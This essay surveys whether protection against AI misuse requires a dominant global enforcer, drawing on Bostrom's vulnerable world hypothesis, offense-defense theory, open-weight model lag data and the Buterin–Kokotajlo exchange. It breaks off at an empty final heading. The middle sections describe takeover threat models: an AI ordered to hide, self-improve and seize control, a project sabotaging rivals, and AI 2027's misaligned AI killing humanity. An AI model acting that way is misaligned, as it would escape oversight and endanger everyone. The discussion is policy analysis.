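# Does Protection Against AI Misuse Require a Hegemon?

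## The question and the terms it depends on

AI misuse is people's deliberate use of artificial intelligence to cause large-scale harm, for instance by engineering a pathogen or shutting down a power grid. Much writing on AI safety centers on a different danger, that an AI system might act against the people who run it. Misuse can happen without any malfunction, because the system is following the instructions of people who intend harm.

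Writers on the subject largely agree that some people would give such orders, but disagree about what could stop them. Some argue that only a dominant power that can set and enforce security rules for everyone can prevent catastrophe in a world full of capable AI systems. Others argue that many states, companies and individuals with their own AI can keep one another safe if they devote enough resources to defense. These writers disagree mostly about facts, but much of their disagreement comes from how they use words.

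### Why solving alignment leaves misuse open

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, counts an AI as aligned with its operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do." He called this property intent alignment in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. The definition concerns only the system's motives. An assistant that mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges still counts as aligned, because it was trying to buy what that person wanted.

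An AI can meet the definition of intent-aligned even if its operator's wishes are bad. If a murderer and a doctor both ask which dose of a heart drug is lethal, an intent-aligned AI tries equally hard to help each of them. Reliable alignment may even make misuse worse, because an AI that sometimes ignores its operator is less useful as a weapon.

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. A model that refuses is following its developer's wishes over its user's, which helps prevent misuse as long as the developer means well and keeps control of the model. This training does not protect against a government that builds its own system, or against someone who downloads a model and retrains it to comply.

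The whole debate assumes that alignment works, which separates the problem of misuse from the problem of accidents. As of December 2026, no developer can guarantee that alignment works, and Christiano calls its definition "extremely imprecise," since nobody has settled what "trying" and "wanting" mean in this setting. If alignment can fail, each additional owner of powerful AI also adds a chance of an accident, which is a separate reason to limit who may build it.

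### Two kinds of attacker

Misuse covers two threats, and arguments about hegemons often slide from one to the other.

One comes from small groups or lone individuals who would cause mass destruction even at the cost of their own lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which argues that some future technology may devastate civilization by default, calls such people the "apocalyptic residual." Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. The figure is a guess, and the number who can't be deterred may be smaller than the number who might attack, because Bostrom's list of motives for destroying a city includes extortion, and an extortionist presumably wants to survive. But the threat of punishment does little to deter someone who is ready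 to die. Mostly, a lack of means has kept such people from killing millions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had a nuclear weapon.

Rival states differ in that they are few, their locations are known, and they have cities and governments to lose, so the prospect of retaliation can restrain them. The danger is that their situation can push them to attack even if their motives are ordinary. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes a nuclear first strike safe for whoever launches it. Two governments that both want peace might then each attack for fear that the other will.

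A state needs to find plotters from the apocalyptic residual before they act, but it needs deterrence or an agreement that holds to protect itself from another state. Bostrom describes a separate gap in the present world order for each threat, and warns that closing one could widen the other. His reason is that governments with more control over their own populations have historically been able to fight bloodier wars, because they could tax, conscript and persuade more effectively.

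The two threats overlap in one case. Suppose a single release of a pathogen could kill billions. A country that refused to police its own laboratories, perhaps out of respect for its citizens' privacy, would then endanger everyone else, and somebody would need the power to make it police them. Much of the case for a hegemon depends on this step from policing individuals to policing states.

### Four arrangements, and what people mean by "hegemon"

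*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level." It is one of four arrangements that need to be distinguished in this debate.

| Arrangement | Who sets the security rules | What happens to a state that refuses them |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One agency that no rival can threaten | It has no independent power with which to refuse |
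| Hegemon | One dominant actor, usually a state; others still run most of their own affairs | The dominant actor compels it |
| Enforcing coalition | Several powers jointly, none of them dominant alone | The members act against it, if they can stay united |
| Balance with no common enforcer | Each actor for itself, with whatever allies it has | Nothing, unless others feel threatened enough to act |

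Bostrom's term "singleton" covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces on everyone else. A singleton may contain many different independent groups pursuing their own ends, but it must be able to put down any threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxation and territory. A hegemon needs much less power. It has to win on security questions, but it can leave taxes alone, and another power may one day overtake it.

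People who say that safety requires a hegemon often mean something looser than a dominant state. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom argues for the ability to stop civilization-scale destruction wherever it starts, but leaves open who should hold it. It could be an international institution or, in theory, one superpower strong enough to impose a scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency. Any of the arrangements in the first three rows of the table might qualify, if its enforcement were reliable enough.

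Opponents tend to picture something harsher. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner opposes trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands indefinitely, arguing that the controls would grow more and more invasive and still fail. Toner does not use the word "hegemon," and this objection to permanent control would apply to a treaty organization as much as to a superpower. Toner does accept limited measures to delay the spread of a dangerous capability.

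Some of the disagreement is therefore about words. A person who wants "global governance" with inspectors and a person who rejects "hegemony" but would sign a binding treaty may be describing the same institution. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. Some would call that an enforcing coalition, and others would call it American dominance exercised through international bodies. The choice of words doesn't settle whether the world needs common enforcement at all, or whether enforcement works only if one power dominates. From here on, "hegemon" has the narrow sense given in the table.

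### The terms of attack and defense

The **offense-defense balance** is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, given what each side spends. Defense has the advantage if a forty-dollar bicycle lock holds off a thief with four hundred dollars' worth of tools, and offense has it if a five-dollar tool opens every lock on the market. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) similarly asked whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar to offset each dollar its opponent spends on forces for attack. He treated as a separate question whether the side that strikes first has an advantage, given the forces both sides already have. The cost ratio mainly drives arms races, while the advantage of striking first determines how dangerous a crisis becomes.

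Jervis had armies in mind, so his test needs care when one side is a terrorist cell. A whole society can outspend such a cell by a factor of a million, so it can afford to defend itself even if defense costs much more than attack. But the cell chooses the target and may need to succeed only once. There is also no reason to expect the balance between offense and defense to be the same for every use of AI. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight, but nobody can protect millions of people from an airborne pathogen that quickly.

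Defenders can spend money on two broad kinds of protection. **Passive defense** makes targets hard to harm whoever the attacker is, as a reinforced cockpit door does on an airliner. **Preventive policing** watches for attacks in preparation and stops them, as an airport security checkpoint does. Passive defense becomes more expensive as the number of targets grows, because every plane needs a door. Policing becomes more expensive and intrudes on more people's privacy as the number of possible attackers grows, because the checkpoint has to examine every passenger. If AI turns almost everyone into a possible attacker, policing has to reach almost everyone. Bostrom accepts this, and says the police must be able to stop even people whom no punishment deters, with near-perfect reliability.

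Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* for putting more weight on defenses of the other kind, because influencing who develops AI and how it spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks good uses along with bad ones. They urge governments to also reduce the harm that follows from a given amount of spread. This might involve measures Toner suggests, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, and better security practices at power and water companies. The two approaches mix in practice. Toner also wants suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which is a mild form of policing.

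All such work takes time, and the time available is the **defensive window**, the period between the first careful actors gaining a dangerous capability and its becoming widely available. Toner calls this the "adaptation buffer." The reasoning behind it is that training the best model in the world costs more every year, while reaching any fixed level of ability costs less every year once somebody has reached it. A task that demands a world-class computing cluster can often be done just a couple of years later on a laptop with a good gaming chip. A rule that tracks the most advanced systems can therefore concentrate on a few very large projects, but a rule meant to keep a particular ability out of circulation has to cover more and more people, and eventually it fails.

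On this account, defenders can count only on the window. They can lengthen it by delaying the release of new models or by forecasting a dangerous ability before it appears. Toner admits that it may still be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already released models far better at hacking, which would leave almost no window.

The last term, **security dilemma**, comes from international relations and describes a situation in which the measures one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to arm. Jervis contrasts this with ordinary life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. A navy large enough to protect a country's shipping can also raid coasts and cut off trade, so neighboring states have reason to worry whatever its owner intends. Clean indoor air and well-tested software resemble window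 bars. The ability to inspect foreign data centers by force, or to disable them, resembles a navy, and a state that wanted to become a hegemon would have to build something of the kind. Some cases fall in between. A vaccine is purely protective, but it would not reassure other states if the only country that had it also kept the virus.

### How far powerful AI has spread by late 2026

A balance among many actors requires many actors to have comparable AI, and to a considerable extent they do. In October 2026 the leading models had similar scores on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 53 for each of three others, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights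 leadership*, names Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta among the developers just behind.

That makes at least seven companies, based in only two countries, the United States and China. The world looks more multipolar if one counts the firms than if one counts the governments that could take charge of them.

Small groups get access mainly through open-weight models. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model without supervision and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models trail closed ones by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship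 open models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind when they were released.

Other measurements give somewhat different figures. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The larger figure may well be more accurate, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The lag can also differ for a particular dangerous skill, such as hacking.

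These numbers only approximate the length of the defensive window. Companies may have stronger models that they have not released, as Raschka notes, and if they use those models for defense, the window opens earlier than the public record suggests. It may also close later, because not everyone who can download a model can run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. That is far more than a home graphics card can hold, though a group that can rent servers could still run the model. Still, a few months is very little time to develop a vaccine or refit a power grid, so defenders who start only when the capability appears will usually be late.

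The case for a hegemon holds only if two claims are both true. The first is that a few people with AI could do enormous harm before anyone could protect the targets. The second is that independent powers can't be relied on to police such people, or to restrain one another, without a dominant state above them. Evidence that affordable defenses keep that harm small, and that rival states can deter one another, would favor a balance among many actors. If defenses fall short but several powers prove able to enforce common rules, those powers can provide the enforcement the world needs without a hegemon.

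## Theoretical arguments that one enforcer is needed

The best-known argument for common enforcement is about technology in general, with AI as one of several examples. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

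### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, which is partly why only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

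Szilard would have tried secrecy, and it would have failed. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Suppose the American government then banned nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. Students and professors who had lost their jobs would guess at the reason, and some would guess correctly. Careless employees and spies would leak the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it independently.

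Next the government tries to control the materials, but it can't confiscate all the glass and metal in a modern economy. Extortionists, nihilists and people with grudges begin to destroy cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, society survives without electricity or glass, with police raids and a network of paid informers. In his pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

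Nobody's good judgment prevented this history. Physics happened to make the bomb expensive.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom generalizes from the example. His **vulnerable world hypothesis** is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely," unless civilization leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half the 15 percent threshold.

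The semi-anarchic default condition, which is roughly how the world works now, has three features. First, states can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make even the most widely hated crimes virtually impossible. Second, states have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and governments have a wide range of motives, with many acting from self-interest and a few belonging to the apocalyptic residual.

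Two of the vulnerabilities in Bostrom's typology bear directly on misuse. A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it. A technology that is somewhat harder to use can still qualify if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky nuclear bomb in a year, most cities might survive, so Bostrom is unsure that this would count. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, only one team anywhere would have to succeed, and he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in an afternoon, no one would need to target the whole world to devastate civilization, because hundreds of unconnected people would each destroy a city for their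 own reasons.

A Type-2a vulnerability exists when powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom models this on the Cold War. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could strike back after a nuclear attack, partly because neither could expect to find all of the other's missile submarines. Before then, American war plans had leaned much further toward striking first in a crisis. Bostrom imagines a world where a few technical facts are different and a first strike is safe for the attacker, because submarines are easy to track, missile launches are hard to detect, and one warhead can destroy others from farther away.

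AI could contribute to both kinds of danger. It might give individuals abilities that once required a trained team, and Bostrom lists it among the technologies that could make a first strike attractive. He sees a related problem in the race to build superhuman AI, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless rival.

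### Why Bostrom looks beyond milder measures

Bostrom argues that deterrence, secrecy and restrictions on materials are useful, but that none is a general solution. Deterrence does not work on what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Censorship may delay the spread of a discovery, but it can't stop a scientist elsewhere from making the same discovery. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium have helped to limit the number of nuclear states, but similar controls would be useless against a weapon made from common materials such as glass and batteries.

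Bostrom still recommends such measures where they fit. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make all synthetic DNA to order, so that nobody has a private synthesis machine. Laboratories could also check the backgrounds of staff who work with dangerous organisms. These steps protect against particular threats, perhaps only for a while. Bostrom expects even less from efforts to reduce the number of people who want mass destruction. He guesses that halving their number would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to cause devastation.

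That leaves much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance between them. To show what the policing could involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP.

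The $140 is a threshold rather than a forecast of the price, and for eight billion people it comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. Bostrom thinks that cheaper cameras, cheaper computing and better AI may soon make the system affordable, and that savings from reducing ordinary crime could cover its cost. Reliability may be a harder problem than price. A system that stopped 999 of every thousand plotters would be very effective against bombs that each destroy one city, but it might still fail against a pathogen that needs to be released only once.

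Bostrom also doubts that governments can wait for the danger to appear. A laboratory might publish a result and a blogger might explain a week later how anyone could use it to kill, leaving days or even hours to respond. A worldwide surveillance system would take years to build. Treaties can take longer, because governments argue over terms and one may change its mind while another is being persuaded. The superpowers recognized for decades that nuclear war could destroy them and still kept most of their weapons. He therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he admits that this would make tyranny easier.

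He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He considers it a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and says the strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is. But he doesn't say whether either would be good overall, because he has not weighed the arguments against them. He also says that one superpower's dominance could in theory be enough to stop a catastrophe, but he does not recommend it.

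### Judging whether the world is vulnerable

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that civilization is extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make its own destruction near-inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. Ordinary experiments can't decide between the two hypotheses because they concern all possible future technologies. The danger of an invention also depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, threatens a city much less when the city has fire brigades and flame-resistant materials.

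Nielsen argues that people seldom discover dangerous weapons by accident, and usually need to understand nature well enough to search in the right place. The fact that nobody has stumbled on an easy way to destroy the world therefore does not show, in his view, that none exists. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and a chemist who found this out could set the sands alight with a little oxygen and an intense spark. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this planet. If his general point is correct, AI that speeds up research would also speed up the discovery of any such dangers on Earth.

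The online essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* is more optimistic because the worst attacks have not happened, even though some people want to do terrible things and the means seem to exist. Perhaps such attacks are harder than they look, the people who want them are less competent than others fear, or present precautions work better than critics believe. The essay adds that governments can sometimes negotiate with people who use violence for a purpose, and that those who want catastrophe for its own sake are fewer and probably less capable. This is good evidence about the present, but weaker evidence about the kind of technology Bostrom has in mind, which requires no competence to use.

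In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating invention as a blind draw from an urn. New technologies build on existing ones, so he thinks researchers could map the space of possible inventions and find the dangerous regions before anyone reaches them. He is also more hopeful than Bostrom about shrinking the apocalyptic residual, because he believes totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of it. His example is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humankind after persecution in China's Cultural Revolution. Because the example is fictional, it can only suggest where to look for evidence. If Ćirković is right, though, harsh surveillance could create some of the attackers it is meant to catch.

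Ćirković offers both proposals as additions to Bostrom's policies. Even a perfect map would not by itself keep everyone out of the dangerous regions.

### Self-improving AI with many owners

A narrower argument is about one dangerous invention, AI that can improve its own abilities with little human help. It assumes that engineers have achieved intent alignment, so the AI does what its operators want. The people who run AI projects have reasons to aim for intent alignment. They prefer their own values to the average of everyone else's, many of them like power, and an AI that takes instructions is probably easier to build and correct than one that uses its own judgment to pursue the good of humanity.

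The first project to succeed could try a **pivotal act**, a decisive step that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. But if AI improves gradually, the leading project will have no miraculous weapon for this. It would have to sabotage its rivals, probably by hacking them, and then monitor the world to prevent new projects. The attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try. If nobody tries, self-improving AI will spread to more and more owners.

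Eventually one owner orders an AI to hide, improve itself and take over. Better network security might not help, because the AI could work outside the networks defenders watch. It could direct robots to build factories that make more robots, underground or even away from Earth, and develop a weapon nobody has prepared for. If the first owner to try this wins, every owner has a reason to try it before the others do.

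The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody attacked. People who play the game repeatedly can often keep the peace because they can punish an attacker in the next round, which is impossible if the attack wins everything.

Owners may not all be in that position. Those who would rather share a peaceful world than rule a ruined one are playing what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which attacking makes sense only for someone who expects an attack. Peace can then last as long as all the owners trust each other, which gets harder as their number grows. If, for illustration, each owner independently had a 1 percent chance of attacking in any given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 5 percent with five owners and 63 percent with a hundred.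 With five owners, the cumulative chance would reach 63 percent after twenty years.

Proponents can therefore accept that a handful of governments might survive for a time with such AI, as nine states have so far survived with nuclear weapons, but they doubt that this could last. However, the invented numbers don't account for alliances. Owners who feel threatened can band together, and the prospect of fighting all of them at once might discourage an aggressor. Proponents hope that the first few owners will see the danger, agree to stop further development, and use their AI to enforce the ban, acting as a coalition rather than a hegemon.

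### Attackers choose the weakest front

How urgent this is depends on what kinds of attack are possible. Preemption, meaning stopping others before they have the dangerous AI, is necessary if some kind of attack meets two conditions. First, it favors attackers over defenders, or the more intelligent side over the side with more resources. Second, an attacker can prepare it with few resources or without anyone noticing.

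The role of intelligence is easiest to see in a battle between two drone fleets, each controlled by an AI. If a slightly smarter AI can beat a fleet ten times larger, the rest of the world gains little from having more drones. If twice as many drones can make up for the difference in intelligence, many weaker actors can defend themselves by pooling their drones.

Whether a ban on a weapon could work depends on how much the weapon costs to make and how easily it can be hidden. Nuclear weapons greatly favor the attacker, but making them requires scarce material and a difficult industrial process, which other governments can look for and restrict. Bostrom's bomb of glass and metal would be cheap and easy to hide.

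Advanced AI is still expensive to develop and hard to hide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, points out that training it takes many specialized chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and which inspectors can detect and count. It also warns that better algorithms may reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, and that more countries may learn to make these chips.

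Proponents of preemption think that some route meeting the condition is likely to exist, because attackers choose where to fight and will look for an exception even if defenders have the advantage almost everywhere. This is a form of adverse selection, as when the people most likely to fall ill buy the most insurance. If defenders have a 95 percent chance of holding each of ten independent fronts, they have only about a 60 percent chance of holding all ten. New technology keeps opening new fronts, so success one year doesn't guarantee success the next.

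*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* applies this reasoning to the strategy of speeding up defensive technology, which Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has promoted. For the strategy to work by itself, defenses would have to be good enough in every relevant domain. According to the paper, that is too much to expect, and deterrence is unlikely to cover the gaps.

Defense is already weak on some fronts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) observes that a cure for an engineered pathogen would arrive after the attack, because developing one is slow and complex. Operators of critical infrastructure may be unable to patch software promptly because the system has to run without interruption or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. The paper also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American program of the 1980s to intercept nuclear missiles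 in flight, which cost a great deal and never produced an impermeable shield.

These examples don't establish the overall balance between offense and defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how to shift that balance toward defense as an open question, though it cites a study suggesting that offense has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage.

If biology were the only area highly vulnerable to misuse, governments could police laboratories and suppliers of genetic material without watching everyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, though skeptical of defense, suggests that strong controls on the supply chains of dangerous technologies would make a defensive strategy more workable. The case for general surveillance is much stronger if many areas are vulnerable, or if nobody can predict which will be next.

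### Whether the first attacker really wins

Proponents of the argument about self-improving AI say both that a pivotal act would be hard and that the first attacker would win. These claims are in tension because winning would include stopping everyone else from building a rival AI, which is what a pivotal act does. If the leading project can do this, a careful leader can do it early and prevent the contest. If no project can, an aggressor can't keep new rivals from appearing after its attack, so there is much less reason to hurry.

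Proponents reply that an act can be feasible and still be terrible. A careful government would want to stop dangerous projects without killing millions of people, which takes precise sabotage and long monitoring. An attacker willing to rule over ruins only has to destroy. Careful leaders may therefore hesitate until only a very bloody attack would work, and someone ruthless may move first.

The reply removes the contradiction, because destroying rivals can be easier than restraining them. But it also weakens the case for relying on a hegemon. If ruthlessness helps a power win the contest, the winner may well be one that nobody would have chosen to police the world.

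Another reason for doubt is that weapons that heavily favor the attacker have historically been rare, and success on one front has often failed to decide a war. German submarines badly disrupted Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine, but this did not bring the quick victory one might expect from the weakest-front argument. Defenders have also tended to find ways to counter new weapons, as navies did when they built ironclad ships to withstand cannon fire and organized convoys against submarines.

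Proponents answer that most wars have been about taking something. A conqueror who wants land, cities and taxpayers can't use the most destructive methods. Russia has enough nuclear weapons to annihilate Ukraine, but doing so would not have given it a country to rule. They add that the historical record may be misleading, because evenly matched wars last long enough to be remembered, while a hopelessly outmatched side often gives in or never fights.

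The point about motives is more persuasive for the apocalyptic residual, who want the destruction itself, than for states. A government that has held back because it values its cities and trade will still have that reason to hold back when it has AI, unless it comes to believe that its rivals are about to destroy it. A vulnerability in Bostrom's sense closes once countermeasures make protection affordable, so much depends on whether defenders reach that point in time. Shipowners could absorb months of losses while navies organized convoys, but a population facing a fast-spreading pathogen might not have that long.

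### From common enforcement to a single enforcer

If a dangerous route of attack exists and defenders can't close it in time, somebody has to police it everywhere. It doesn't follow that one dominant power must do so, and Bostrom's argument leaves that open. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favors an internationally coordinated halt to dangerous AI development and warns that using a decisive military lead to coerce other countries would risk war.

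The main theoretical advantage of a single power is speed. Bostrom notes that one state could impose a scheme faster than many states could negotiate one. But it would need overwhelming strength to do so, and he adds that a world with such a state probably already has a weak form of global governance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that if explosive AI-driven growth made one country or coalition much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, that country or coalition could become the world's government in practice. The paper also considers the possibility that major powers would agree to stronger global governance to manage this growth.

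An agreement of that kind may be easiest to reach while the powers are still close to equal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, observes that deals between people or countries work only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other. He is mainly discussing whether humans could bargain with a superhuman AI, but a country that pulls far enough ahead of others also has less reason to accept limits on itself. Bengio also wants to make sure that no single government can abuse superhuman AI, and says that the political institutions needed to prevent this do not yet exist.

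Nielsen thinks surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is, but several parties can share control of a single surveillance system. Bostrom describes a system that works only when multiple independent parties give permission, and that shows each decision-maker only the information the task requires. Nielsen hopes researchers can go further and develop surveillance with strong guarantees for liberty, and notes that few existing systems have had serious outside oversight or competition.

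Shared control is slow. A coalition whose members have to consult one another could deal with a threat that builds over months. But if a recipe for mass destruction were spreading within hours, the members would need to have already authorized an agency to act in any country without consulting them. That agency would be close to a singleton on that one issue.

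## Theoretical arguments that many actors can keep the peace

Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues in *My response to AI 2027* that people attacked with powerful new tools would have new tools too. He therefore finds it unrealistic to imagine them with only their old defenses, as people who argue for a common enforcer often do.

AI 2027 is a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors released in April 2025. In one of its endings, American and Chinese companies race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and end up with AI whose goals nobody intended. In mid-2030, that AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. No person orders the attack, so it isn't misuse. But Buterin's reply is mostly about what defenders could do, and much of it applies equally if a government or a terrorist group gives the orders.

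### Stronger attackers and stronger defenders

In the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin doubts that people with such technology would be as easy to infect as people are today. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors in buildings. He expects these measures to stop many airborne diseases from spreading, and he thinks that software will eventually favor the defender as well.

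The defense doesn't have to be perfect. A high chance that an attack would at least partly fail may deter an attacker that already holds a powerful position and so has a lot to lose. This argument applies better to governments than to the apocalyptic residual, whose members might accept a partial success.

Buterin names three conditions for this to work. Local authorities that the attacker doesn't control must run physical security, which would not be the case if every government bought its systems from one supplier. The attacker must be unable to hack every country's defenses at once. And the attacker must not control public information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. To meet the last condition, Buterin wants people to have AI on their own devices that works for them and warns them of manipulation. An early example is a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for scams and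 rumors. He admits that universal adoption would take a long time, but thinks protecting politicians, civil servants and key people in companies might be enough at first.

Buterin argues that defense is hopeless only if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, so spreading technology is itself a form of protection. By this reasoning, opposing open-weight models is risky, and so is helping an American company win a race against China. However, Buterin does not want to speed up the most advanced AI, even if its developers publish it. He would slow down superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced computing hardware that also applies to armed forces. His multipolar world would therefore need common rules and someone to enforce them.

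Buterin also wants defenders to rely more on passive defense ("armor the sheep") and less on preventive policing ("hunt down all the wolves"). He argues that worldwide policing is unworkable without a hegemon because each state would see the others' policing powers as a threat. A powerful AI might also take over a central surveillance system and use it for attack.

His advice to spread technology works better against rival states than against lone attackers. He says he worries most about military-adjacent actors, and having comparable AI in several countries helps against them. But wide access also equips lone attackers. A model that helps a small country design vaccines may also help a cult design a pathogen, and the cult doesn't need to match anyone's army. To counter that threat, the protection itself has to spread quickly.

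### Police and body armor

Kokotajlo replied in comments on a repost of Buterin's essay. In Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he agrees that protecting potential victims is better where possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers, because giving everyone body armor wouldn't be feasible. He would decide case by case whether to protect potential victims or police attackers.

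The comparison with murder is a fair objection to relying on armor alone. It shows why some policing is necessary, but not that policing could be reliable enough. Police usually investigate a murder after it has happened, and a society can survive the murders they fail to prevent, but it might not survive one successful release of an engineered pathogen.

Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about the assumption that building one dominant AI is the only way forward. He wants countries to govern advanced AI together, under an arrangement that would be a hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. He believes this could work even if attack generally beats defense. One commenter, Noah Weinberger, replied that the Security Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can each veto its decisions.

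### How much a six-month lead matters

The more difficult disagreement is about how far behind defenders' AI can be. Kokotajlo fears that if AI is improving very fast, defenders whose AI is six months behind will lose, because the stronger AI may find a strategy they haven't thought of or a way to sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of them would need trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

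He also expects the leading companies to buy their competitors, merge with them or drive them out of business. A country that resists hacking can still lose a war. To stay independent, France would have to secure its power grid and also hold off an army of robots built by the world's largest economies.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who took part in the same discussion, thinks a six-month delay would be fine because building physical infrastructure takes years. A company with the best AI in January might not have its factories and drones until long after its rivals had caught up. On this view, it would be enough for one company to solve alignment, since its AI could help everyone else defend themselves. That is a reason not to merge all the leading projects into one.

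Whether Davidson is right depends on which side has more to build. *The polarity problem* is a draft paper whose authors think a world with several superintelligences is likely to be safer for humanity than a world with one. In the paper's simplest case, a defense is ready in time if the defender's lag plus the time needed to develop the defense is shorter than the time the attacker needs to develop the attack.

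Suppose defenders lag by six months and an attack takes three years to build. A defense that takes two years to build is ready six months before the attack. One that takes three years is six months late, although defenders building at a steady pace would have finished five-sixths of it when the attack came. If the attack takes only two months to build, it comes before the defenders have started. Long construction times therefore help against a robot army, but they help much less against a pathogen or a computer virus.

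Defenders can improve these figures by starting early. Air filters and germ-killing lamps already exist, and Toner notes that many useful defenses don't involve AI. But defenses that are technically possible may still go unfunded. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people will start early, and asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

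The companies are currently closer together than Kokotajlo fears, since even the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed one. But he is worried about a period when AI does most of the research, and a three-month lead could then mean a much larger gap in capability than it does now.

### Copying a rival's strategy

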